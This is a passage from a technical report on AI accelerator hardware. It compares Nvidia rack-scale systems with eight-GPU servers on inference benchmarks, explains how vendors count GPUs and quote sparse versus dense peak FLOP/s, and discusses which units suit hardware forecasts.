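MLPerf, an industry consortium's benchmark, provides some evidence for a dense model. On the interactive test with Llama 3.1 405B, the GB200 NVL72 achieved nearly 50% more performance per GPU than a B200 server, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. The rack again separated prefill from decode while the server did not. GamesBeat attributes the gain largely to that method, so the larger domain itself presumably contributed well below 50%.

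### Coding agents and single users

Tests with short, fixed-length prompts leave out much of what happens when a model works as a coding agent. Each new request repeats the previous conversation, so the prompt becomes very long, but the system can reuse most of it from the KV cache. SemiAnalysis built a second benchmark, AgentX, by recording and replaying its own staff's sessions with Claude Code. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report a median of 88,000 input tokens but only 413 output tokens per request for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

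A larger domain helps less reliably in these sessions. SemiAnalysis found that B200 servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 110 tokens per second per user delivered 14% more throughput per GPU than the GB200 NVL72. It also found that at 96 tokens per second per user, the GB300 NVL72 delivered 2.4 times as much as the B200 servers. The two racks have the same number of GPUs and the same NVLink bandwidth, so the domain alone cannot explain the difference in their results.

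Memory is a more likely reason. The GB300 has 288 gigabytes per GPU, compared with 192 for the GB200. In a fixed-length test of the same model, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found up to 2.83 times the throughput on the GB300 and attributed it to a configuration that did not fit in the GB200's memory. Long conversations need even more memory for their cache. Quilici and colleagues found that a group of B300s could keep the cache for about 43 million tokens in HBM, compared with 22 million for B200s. The cache in HBM covered 91% of the input on the B300s and 73% on the B200s, even though the B200s were handling about half as many sessions.

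The racks did worst with MiniMax M3, a smaller model with 432 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that eight-GPU servers beat the corresponding racks on throughput per dollar. One reason is that the software sending each request to the GPUs that hold its cache can become the bottleneck before the network does. Another is that the model runs well on very few GPUs. The best configuration split it across two B300s, and none of the best decode configurations used expert parallelism.

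Better software could change these rankings. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to improve the racks' results for MiniMax M3, and notes that nobody has yet written well-tuned code for running this model across many GPUs. Quilici and colleagues report that a vLLM update in August 2026 was enough to move the B200 ahead of AMD's MI355X in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Software could erase a 14% lead just as easily, but a model that fits on two GPUs will probably still gain nothing from a large domain.

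A larger domain helps even less when the goal is the highest possible speed for a single user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that compiles all the steps of decode into one continuous operation instead of launching thousands of small ones. On one eight-GPU B200 server, it produced 340 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. The fastest earlier result was 181, on a GB300 NVL72 with ordinary software.

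The time spent launching and synchronising operations is part of α in the communication model, and it delays computation in the same way. SemiAnalysis calculates that the B200 server could generate about 3,000 tokens per second with 4-bit weights if memory bandwidth were the only limit. Actual speeds are so far below this that removing fixed delays helps much more than adding GPUs. However, TileRT serves only one request at a time, so its total output is low. It produced 160 tokens per second per GPU, while the rack produced about 240 per GPU with 12 requests at once, giving each user 154 tokens per second.

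### Where the larger domain pays

The evidence favours a 72-GPU domain most clearly for serving large mixture-of-experts models at moderately high speeds, roughly 75 to 175 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1. A chat or reasoning service may well operate in this range. For overnight batch work, the same test suggests a gain of about 15% per GPU, which barely covers the rack's higher cost. There is little reason to use a rack for small models or for services built to serve a single user at very high speed. In training, a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.3 times seems reasonable to expect from a well-planned run, with larger gains possible when expert traffic would otherwise cross the scale-out network.

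Reinforcement learning involves both inference and training. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating tokens takes much of the time, so a domain that speeds up inference also speeds up this training.

Suppose generation takes 60% of the time and the larger domain speeds up the remaining 40% by a factor of 1.18. If it also doubles the speed of generation, the whole run becomes about 1.56 times as fast. But no user is waiting for the answers, so the operator can use very large batches, for which the larger domain's advantage was only a factor of 1.15. The whole run would then be about 1.16 times as fast. The true gain probably lies between these values, because a few very long answers can delay the next training step, and generating each of them faster shortens that delay.

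Developers also choose a model's structure to suit their hardware, so tests of existing models don't fully show what a larger domain makes possible. DeepSeek designed V3 to train on eight-GPU servers, and its 256 experts divide evenly among 8, 32 or 64 GPUs but not among 72. A developer who plans to serve a model only from racks could use more experts and rely on the fast links to reach them. Such a model would run poorly on eight-GPU servers, so testing it on both systems would show a larger advantage for the rack than current results do.

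Model size is another reason for a larger domain. Quilici and colleagues point out that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for a server with eight B200s. An operator can split it across servers with a pipeline, but until recently vLLM could not combine a pipeline with speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, so the B200s performed very poorly. AMD's MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 180 for the B200, so eight of them can hold the model. On part of the performance range, they even delivered more per dollar than the GB300 NVL72. Packages with more memory can therefore delay the need for a larger domain, at least until models become too large for them as well.

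## How vendors count GPUs and quote peak FLOP/s

Measured speeds exist only for some models and systems, so buyers of a new or planned machine have to rely on the vendor's GPU count and peak FLOP/s. Nvidia has changed how it states both figures.

### One rack with two names

At its GTC conference in March 2025, Nvidia presented its Rubin-generation rack as the Vera Rubin NVL144. It had 72 packages in the same Oberon cabinet as the GB200 NVL72, but Huang wanted the name to count dies, and each package has two. He apologised on stage for the change, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*. Blackwell packages also have two dies, so the GB200 NVL72 would have been an NVL144 under the same rule. The new name was easy to misread, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Rubin would offer 144 GPUs, compared with 72 for Blackwell Ultra.

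Nvidia used the same rule to count its sales. NVIDIA's (2025) keynote slides show that the four largest US cloud companies bought 1.3 million GPUs of the H100's generation in 2024 and 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs in the first months of 2025, counting each Blackwell package as two GPUs, one per die. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) gives the Blackwell purchases as 1.8 million packages. Purchases rose by 38% in packages and by 177% in dies. The die count is the better guide to how much silicon the companies bought, but a reader who took 1.3 million and 3.6 million as package counts would have overstated the growth.

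At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia went back to counting packages and renamed the same rack the Vera Rubin NVL72. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said the company was "just being consistent" with its practice for Blackwell, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

Two months later, Nvidia reused the name NVL144 for a Kyber rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages. It also changed the meaning of NVL576. The die counts for Rubin Ultra are based on the four-die package that Nvidia showed. The two-die version that SemiAnalysis reported would halve them.

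| Name | Announced | Packages | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | March 2025 | 72 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | March 2025 | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | March 2026 | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | March 2026 | 576 | 2,304 |

The date of an article usually shows which NVL144 it refers to. Another product with a similar name, the Vera Rubin NVL144 CPX, adds a second type of chip for processing long prompts. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Rubin CPX GPU for massive-context inference for 2026* puts it at 8 exaFLOP/s, compared with 3.6 for the plain NVL144 of 2025.

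Other vendors count packages. AMD's Helios has 72 MI455X packages with eight small compute dies each, so it would be a 576-GPU rack if AMD counted compute dies. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, joked that AMD should be selling its eight-package MI300X server as a 64-GPU system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is named for its 384 packages, although each has two dies, and Google measures its TPU pods in chips. Packages are therefore the easiest common unit, even though the amount of silicon in them varies.

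### The choices behind a peak rate

A peak rate is the product of three numbers:

peak = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so a reader has to double any figure given in multiply-adds. Vendors normally calculate the peak at the boost clock speed, which a chip can hold only while its power supply and cooling allow. A GB200 package peaks at 2.5 petaFLOP/s in dense bfloat16 (BF16), compared with Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 for the B200. Both use the same type of dies, but the GB200 probably peaks higher because it has a higher power limit and can run at a higher clock speed.

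The quoted peak rate depends most on the number format. For a single Rubin package, NVIDIA lists 35 petaFLOP/s for training in NVFP4, 17.5 in FP8, 4 in BF16 and 0.13 in FP32. Halving the length of a format usually doubles the rate, but here the rate more than quadruples from BF16 to FP8. Rates can also differ between formats of the same length. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists 0.25 petaOP/s for 8-bit integers, a seventieth of the FP8 rate.

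Nvidia's sparse figures assume 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four values are non-zero. The chip stores those two values with their positions and skips the multiplications by zero, but Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia advertised the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in FP16 on this basis, twice its dense rate of 989, and claim that nobody uses the feature. On earlier chips, a developer usually has to set half the weights to zero to use it, which can make the model less accurate.

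Bandwidth figures are similarly ambiguous because network vendors usually quote one direction, while Nvidia adds both. The Rubin table lists 0.45 terabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth per GPU for both directions combined, which is 1.8 terabits per second in each direction.

Nvidia advertises 640 terabytes per second of link bandwidth for its rack of Groq LPUs, inference chips that keep their data in SRAM. Patel and colleagues calculate that this figure counts both directions and uses the links' raw signalling rate of 112 gigabits per second. Counting one direction and only the 100 gigabits per second that carry data gives 288 terabytes per second, less than half the advertised figure.

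### Rubin's two NVFP4 figures

Nvidia quotes peaks of 50 petaFLOP/s for inference and 35 petaFLOP/s for training on Rubin. Both figures are for the NVFP4 format, but Nvidia's current specification table labels the inference figure sparse and the training figure dense.

Nvidia's earlier documents were less clear. Its 2025 slides listed "15PF Dense FP4" for Blackwell Ultra and "50PF FP4" for Rubin, and Patel and colleagues read the Rubin figure as dense too. Nvidia's January 2026 launch post put an asterisk beside the 50, but the note read only "Transformer Engine compute". The body of the post attributed the figure to "adaptive compression". A later table, reproduced in *The Rubin Era*, labelled the training figures as dense but did not label the inference figure.

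The compression applies to values the model computes while it runs. In attention, a model scores how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to combine information from those tokens. NVIDIA says Rubin computes the scores densely, then compresses them into the 2:4 form. Softmax and the multiplication after it then process only the remaining values.

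ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia also skips near-zero values in other layers, and that operators turn the feature on with a software setting. According to Nvidia, most models need no changes or further training, and their benchmark results stay close to those of dense computation. If so, Rubin's sparse rate will be more useful than the H100's, because developers will not have to prune their weights. The evidence so far comes from Nvidia and includes an image comparison that ServeTheHome calls "one handpicked data point".

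Nvidia's dense rate for Rubin, 35 petaFLOP/s, is more than half the sparse rate of 50. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* halved the sparse rate and got a dense rate of 25. Doubling 35 would give 70, so some part of the chip or the workload must limit the sparse rate to 50. A workload in which 60% of the operations run at double speed would fit these figures, but limits on power or data supply could have the same effect.

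The choice of figure changes the apparent progress since Blackwell. The rates here are in petaFLOP/s per package.

| Rate | GB200 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| NVFP4, dense | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| NVFP4, sparse | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia's inference comparison | 10 (dense) | 50 (sparse) | 5 |

Nvidia's claim of a fivefold gain thus compares a sparse rate with a dense one. The dense gain over Blackwell Ultra's 15 petaFLOP/s is 2.3-fold. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) expected most software to run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on the GB300 rack without special tuning. That guess, made before the rack shipped, is closer to the dense ratios than to Nvidia's fivefold figure.

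### Decoding three totals

Published peak rates for the GB200 NVL72 can differ by a factor of eight and all be correct, because they use different number formats and some assume sparsity. The datasheet gives 1,440 petaFLOP/s in FP4, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. That is 20 petaFLOP/s for each of the 72 packages, twice the 10 in Nvidia's January table, so the datasheet figure assumes sparsity. The dense rates are 720 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 180 petaFLOP/s in BF16.

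NVIDIA advertises "60 exaflops" for the Vera Rubin POD, which has 1,152 GPUs, without naming a number format. That is about 52 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which suggests NVIDIA used the sparse inference figure of 50 petaFLOP/s. At that rate, the GPUs would total 57.6 exaFLOP/s. NVIDIA may have rounded up or included the POD's Groq racks. Each Groq rack has 256 chips at 1.2 petaFLOP/s in FP8, or about 0.3 exaFLOP/s per rack, so eight racks would make up the difference. The GPUs' combined dense peak is about 40 exaFLOP/s in NVFP4 and 4.6 exaFLOP/s in BF16.

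Nvidia now also quotes totals for a whole 100-megawatt site. For 40,000 Rubin GPUs, it lists 2 zettaFLOP/s (2,000 exaFLOP/s) for NVFP4 inference, 1.4 for NVFP4 training and 0.16 in BF16. These are the per-package rates multiplied by 40,000. But 40,000 GPUs fill about 556 racks, which at 227 kilowatts each would draw 126 megawatts before any cooling. The total is based on the average GPU running below full power, so the GPUs could not all sustain their peak rate at once. At full power, 100 megawatts would supply about 31,700 GPUs even if none of it went to cooling, and their combined dense NVFP4 peak would be 1.1 zettaFLOP/s.

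### Specifications that changed after launch

Nvidia did not announce the cuts to Rubin's memory and NVLink bandwidth. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) dates the change to between 1 and 11 September 2026, based on archived copies of the product page.

| Figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per package (TB/s) | 22 | 19.2 |
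| NVLink bandwidth per package (TB/s) | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Memory bandwidth per rack (TB/s) | 1,580 | 1,400 |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack (TB/s) | 260 | 216 |
| Sparse NVFP4 peak per package (petaFLOP/s) | 50 | 50 |

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* attributes the NVLink cut to poor signal quality, which reportedly forced Nvidia to reduce the signal frequency from 56 to 47 gigahertz. This 16% reduction is close to the 17% fall in bandwidth. The article also reports a cut in the speed of each memory connection from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits per second. Nvidia has not confirmed either explanation. The revised memory bandwidth is still well above the 13 terabytes per second originally planned for Rubin in the 2025 slides.

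A buyer who looked only at FLOP/s would have missed the change, which lowers the maximum decode speed by about 13% when memory bandwidth is the limit. TechRadar notes that Nvidia still advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 rack and has not said whether it recalculated that projection.

The package in Nvidia's eight-GPU server, the HGX Rubin NVL8, now differs from the one in the rack. The server's memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 terabytes per second, or about 16 per GPU, and its dense NVFP4 rate fell from 280 to 270 petaFLOP/s. The name "Rubin" alone therefore no longer identifies a single specification.

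The revision also affects comparisons with AMD. When AMD launched Helios in July 2026, it claimed that Helios had 6% more memory bandwidth than the Vera Rubin rack. Helios has not changed, but its lead over the revised Vera Rubin figure is about 19%. Neither vendor's bandwidth figures come from benchmarks.

### Comparisons across number formats

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is rated at 300 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 1.7 times the dense BF16 rate of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Compared with the 1,440 petaFLOP/s on Nvidia's datasheet, the Huawei system seems to have only a fifth of the performance. The BF16 comparison is fair for jobs that run in 16 bits, but it doesn't reflect Nvidia's advantage in jobs that can use shorter formats. It also doesn't account for the CloudMatrix 384 using 5.3 times as many packages and, according to heise online, almost four times as much power.

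Comparisons between AI systems and scientific supercomputers can be even more misleading. Supercomputer rankings traditionally use measured performance in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), while vendors of AI systems advertise peak performance in 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The headline figure for a Vera Rubin NVL72 is 3,600 petaFLOP/s, which is 1,500 times its 2.4 petaFLOP/s in ordinary FP64.

Even the FP64 figure depends on the method of calculation. Nvidia's January post lists 33 teraFLOP/s per Rubin GPU for the FP64 units and 200 for matrix multiplication, which the chip does by combining several passes in lower-precision formats. The higher figure is useful to scientists whose programs are mostly matrix multiplication, but it does not apply to their other calculations.

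### Converting a headline

These steps turn most announcements into a figure that is comparable with others:

1. Find the number of packages. For Nvidia racks announced between March 2025 and January 2026, check whether the name counts dies.
2. Divide the total by that number and look for the result in the vendor's table for a single package. The matching row usually shows the number format and whether the figure is sparse.
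3. Replace the figure with the dense rate in the format the job will use. If the vendor gives only a sparse rate, halve it for the H100 and the GB200, but take 70% of it for Rubin's NVFP4.
4. Multiply by the number of packages the site can power at the rated clock speed.
5. Compare memory and link bandwidth separately, with links counted in one direction, and note the date of the specification.

Nvidia's 2025 comparison of the Rubin Ultra NVL576 with the GB300 NVL72 probably set a sparse figure against a dense one. Its slides listed 15 exaFLOP/s in FP4 for the Rubin Ultra rack, 14 times the dense figure of 1.1 exaFLOP/s for the GB300 rack. Divided among the 144 planned packages, that is about 104 petaFLOP/s each, close to the 100 on the slide, which is twice Rubin's sparse figure for twice as many dies. At Rubin's ratio of dense to sparse throughput, the dense rate would be about 70 petaFLOP/s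 per package and 10 exaFLOP/s for the rack. The like-for-like gain would then be about ninefold, from twice as many packages and four times as many dies. With two dies per package instead of four, as SemiAnalysis now expects, the gain would be between four- and fivefold.

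## Which unit to use in a hardware forecast

A hardware forecast extends the past growth of a quantity, such as the peak rate per package. The result depends on the quantity chosen because packages, racks and number formats have all changed since the H100, and each quantity reflects only some of those changes.

### Where the recent gains came from

An H100 peaks at 1,980 dense teraFLOP/s in FP8, its shortest floating-point format. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 in FP4, about 4.5 times as much. The B200's second die accounts for a factor of 2, and the shorter format for another factor of 2. That leaves a factor of only 1.14 for all other improvements to each die.

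Rubin has two dies and a four-bit format, like Blackwell, but its dense FP4 rate is 3.5 times that of the GB200. Performance can therefore still rise substantially when packages stop gaining dies and formats stop shrinking, although the evidence above suggests that progress should then slow sharply. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) attributes the gain to three changes. Nvidia increased the number of processing units from 160 to 224 (a factor of 1.4), raised the clock speed from 1.90 to 2.38 gigahertz (a factor of 1.25) and doubled the number of 4-bit and 8-bit operations each unit performs per cycle.

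| Source of the gain | H100 (FP8) to B200 (FP4) | GB200 (FP4) to Rubin (FP4) |
|---|---|---|
| More dies | 2 | 1 |
| Shorter format | 2 | 1 |
| Wider units for short formats | none separated | 2 |
| Other gains per die | 1.14 | 1.75 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Nvidia did not widen the units for BF16. Rubin's rate is 3.5 times the GB200's in FP8 (17.5 petaFLOP/s against 5) but only 1.6 times in BF16 (4 against 2.5). Improvements that help every format account for a factor of about 1.6 in the FP8 gain, and improvements specific to shorter formats account for the remaining factor of 2.2. The extra units and higher clock speed should have raised the BF16 rate by a factor of 1.75, so Nvidia may have rounded the figure down or assumed a lower clock speed for 16-bit work.

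Nvidia had already done something similar within the Blackwell generation. The GB200 had the usual ratio, with FP4 four times as fast as BF16. In Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia increased dense FP4 throughput by half and left BF16 unchanged, which raised the ratio to 6. In Rubin it is 8.75.

Nvidia could probably widen these circuits at least once more. Rubin has 60% more transistors than Blackwell and 40% more processing units, so the transistors per unit rose by only about 14%. The wider circuits evidently did not need much silicon. However, each doubling takes more silicon than the last. If these circuits covered a tenth of a die, doubling them would take another tenth, and doubling them again would take two-tenths more.

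Supplying the circuits with data is also getting harder. At its revised memory bandwidth, Rubin can perform about 1,800 FP4 operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with 1,250 for the GB200. Another doubling of arithmetic throughput would help training and prefill but do little for decode with small batches.

Whether progress per die has slowed depends on the number format. These growth rates use Epoch AI's figures for the V100 and H100 and Nvidia's figures for Rubin.

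| Dense peak per die | V100 to H100, 2017–2022 | H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 50% a year | 19% a year |
| Shortest floating-point format | 71% a year | 72% a year |

Neither row's growth rate is safe to extrapolate. Sustaining 72% a year would require another shorter number format or another redesign every few years, while 19% leaves out gains that many developers can use. In FP8, which both the H100 and Rubin support, the rate per die grew by 45% a year. Some of that growth came from wider circuits, so some slowdown seems likely.

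### Four systems in five units

The table compares four systems in dense BF16, which all of them support. The power figures are vendors' design values, except the one for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts that system's power at 4.1 times that of the GB200 rack, or about 490 kilowatts if the rack draws 120. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and puts the GB200's performance per dollar at 1.76 times the H100's.

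| Dense BF16 peak | H100 server | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per die (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| Per package (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.78 |
| Per system (petaFLOP/s) | 7.9 | 180 | 288 | 300 |
| Per watt of system power (teraFLOP/s) | 0.70 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Per dollar of package price (gigaFLOP/s) | 38 | 67 | no firm price | no comparable figure |

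Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 1.7 times the peak performance of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 per system, but the GB200 has 2.5 times as much per watt and 3.2 times as much per die. Huawei's system fills 16 cabinets, so its peak per cabinet is about a tenth of Nvidia's. For a job that can run in FP4 on Nvidia's rack but needs 16 bits on Huawei's, the GB200 has 2.4 times the peak per system and about ten times the peak per watt.

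Which ranking matters depends on what the buyer is short of. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, which would make the deficit per die matter more than the deficit per watt. They also estimate that Huawei's system needs 2.5 times as much power per operation, 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth, and only 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity. The power deficit is therefore small for an operator who mainly needs memory capacity for long contexts.

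Counting dies is useful for estimating supply. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC supplied Huawei with 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two. A count of 1.85 million packages would not show how much silicon they needed. But dies also differ in size. AMD's MI455X has eight small compute dies, so its rate per die would look poor beside Rubin's. Rates per square millimetre would be fairer, but the data are incomplete, and Epoch AI often has to leave fields in its hardware database empty.

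Packages have the best data, because almost every vendor publishes a peak rate for each one. The main drawback is that a package's silicon and power can grow without changing the count. A shift in the product mix can also distort the count. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled as buyers moved to more powerful models.

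Figures for a whole rack-scale system reflect the pooled memory and fast links that determine how large a model it can serve. But they are a weak basis for a trend, because Nvidia has only three generations of the NVL72 and systems from different vendors range from one cabinet to 16 or more. A forecaster who uses these figures should also state the number of packages and cabinets.

### Performance per watt

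Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's topic page *AI energy use*, which covers research up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year.

Nvidia's recent flagships have not kept up with that rate in 16-bit arithmetic. Rahman lists the H100 at 1.4 teraFLOP/s per watt, and growth of 40% a year from there would have reached about 5.4 by 2026. Dividing BF16 peaks by the power of a single package gives about 2.1 for the GB200 and 1.7 for Rubin. Rubin's figure is somewhat low because it uses the chip's highest power setting, 2,300 watts. Chu and colleagues explain that operators can also choose an 1,800-watt setting, which Nvidia considers the most efficient. Even if the peak did not fall at that setting, Rubin would reach only 2.2.

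The trend looks much better for whole systems and shorter number formats. The table compares an eight-GPU H100 server with the Vera Rubin rack, using the design power of each.

| Format | H100 server (teraFLOP/s per watt) | Vera Rubin NVL72 (teraFLOP/s per watt) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 16% |
| FP8 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 41% |
| FP8 on the H100, FP4 on Rubin | 1.4 | 11 | 68% |

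Part of the improvement comes from the equipment around the packages. The H100 server draws about twice the rated power of its GPUs, while the Vera Rubin rack draws about 1.4 times. Liquid cooling is probably one reason, since it replaces most of the fans. A forecast based only on package power would miss this saving. Vendors cannot repeat it often, because the overhead cannot fall below zero.

Rated power also leaves out the electricity a site needs for networking, cooling and power conversion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total power at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. That ratio should fall as racks like Vera Rubin replace older servers.

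OpenAI's growth gives a rough check at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the company tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold each year, which implies an efficiency gain of about 33% a year. But Epoch AI included improved hardware efficiency in this estimate, so it is not independent evidence for the trend.

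### Performance per dollar

The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI had earlier found that FP32 performance per dollar grew about 33% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years, across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

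The newer estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so the trend moves in steps as buyers change generations. The estimate grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The data cover twelve quarters and include only one such step, which is little to base a forecast on. A forecast that started in the middle of the Blackwell transition would be far too optimistic.

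The estimate also depends on the number format. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak rate in a format by the format's length in bits. For the H100 and GB200, every main format gives about the same result, but for the GB300, FP4 gives a result 50% higher than BF16. Epoch AI's figure of 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar must therefore use FP4. At the same price, the BF16 figure would be only about 1.55 times. A buyer who trains in 16 bits would get less performance per dollar from a GB300 than from the older GB200.

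GB300s accounted for over half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025, so counting them in BF16 would lower that quarter's average from about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar to 1.9. The average would then have grown about 2.1-fold since early 2023 instead of 2.5-fold.

Prices are less certain than peak rates because vendors rarely publish them and large customers negotiate discounts. Epoch AI uses the sale price for Nvidia's chips but the procurement cost for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, because Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out. On these figures, the TPU v6e has 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, partly because the procurement cost leaves out Google's margin. If more companies designed their own chips, average performance per dollar would rise even without technical progress.

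Performance per dollar is still the natural unit for budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 1.7 to match. Spending in Epoch AI's price data grew at close to that rate, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.6.

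### More chips or larger chips

The best evidence on whole clusters comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. It fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The peak 16-bit performance of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6.

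| Yearly growth factor | 16-bit | 8-bit | Fastest of 32, 16 and 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total performance | 2.54 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| Number of chips | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.46 |
| Performance per chip | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.51 |

Growth per chip is faster than Epoch AI's general trend of 36% a year, probably because leading systems use the best chips available. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and poorly represent Google's TPUs and Chinese systems. The 8-bit series starts only in July 2021. Total growth is similar in all three columns, so it looks more reliable than the split between its two parts.

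That split is based largely on single-die packages. Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 dominated the period in turn, and each has one die. If a company replaces 200,000 H100s with 200,000 B200s, the number of packages stays the same and performance per package rises 2.2-fold, but the number of dies doubles and performance per die rises by only 11%.

If vendors doubled the dies in each package every two years, the number of dies per package would grow 1.41 times a year. The same total annual growth of about 2.56 times would then come from 2.26 times as many dies and 1.13 times the performance per die, instead of 1.6 times as many packages and 1.6 times the performance per package. This is an extreme case, since Rubin has no more dies per package than Blackwell, but it shows how counting packages could make growth from using more silicon look like growth from better chip design.

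Pilz and colleagues extrapolate their trends to a leading system in 2030 with 2 million chips, a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. Each chip would need a peak of 10 petaFLOP/s, 2.5 times Rubin's BF16 rate. A package with four improved dies could plausibly reach that, but the system would then contain 8 million dies.

Power is the harder part of this projection. Reaching the same total peak would take 5 million Rubin packages, which would need about 22 gigawatts at the 5 megawatts per 1,152 GPUs in Supermicro's plan. Reaching it with the projected 9 gigawatts would require 2.4 times Rubin's 16-bit performance per watt within about four years, or growth of about 25% a year. The BF16 performance per watt of Nvidia's systems has recently grown by 16% a year. Either the largest clusters will need more power than projected, or developers will have to rely on shorter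 number formats.

### H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent expresses the capacity of any group of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit peak by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (8-bit peak of the chip / 8-bit peak of the H100)

A million of Google's TPU7x chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit avoids counting unequal packages as equal, and it is easier to picture than a FLOP/s figure with 20 zeros. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That much capacity would take about 600,000 GB200 packages or 170,000 Rubins.

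Epoch AI uses 8-bit rates because it believes major AI developers now widely use 8-bit formats. It also notes that the choice of format makes no difference for most chips. This is true of Blackwell, but the choice does matter for Rubin.

| H100s with the same peak | In BF16 | In FP8 | In FP4, against the H100's FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GB200 package | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| One Rubin package | 4.0 | 8.8 | 18 |
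| One Vera Rubin NVL72 | 290 | 640 | 1,270 |

NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which would count as about 350,000 H100-equivalents in FP8 (8-bit) but only 160,000 in BF16 (16-bit). As Rubin replaces Blackwell, totals counted in 8-bit H100-equivalents will therefore rise faster than the capacity for 16-bit work.

The choice of number format can also change comparisons between countries. Pilz and colleagues convert each system to H100-equivalents using its fastest rate in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Their data contain 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of 7.7. Their 16-bit totals give a ratio of 4.8. Many chips in the Chinese systems probably gain less from 8-bit arithmetic than an H100 does, or do not support it. A claim about China's lag should therefore name the format. Both ratios are inexact because the data cover little of the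 world's capacity.

### A three-year projection

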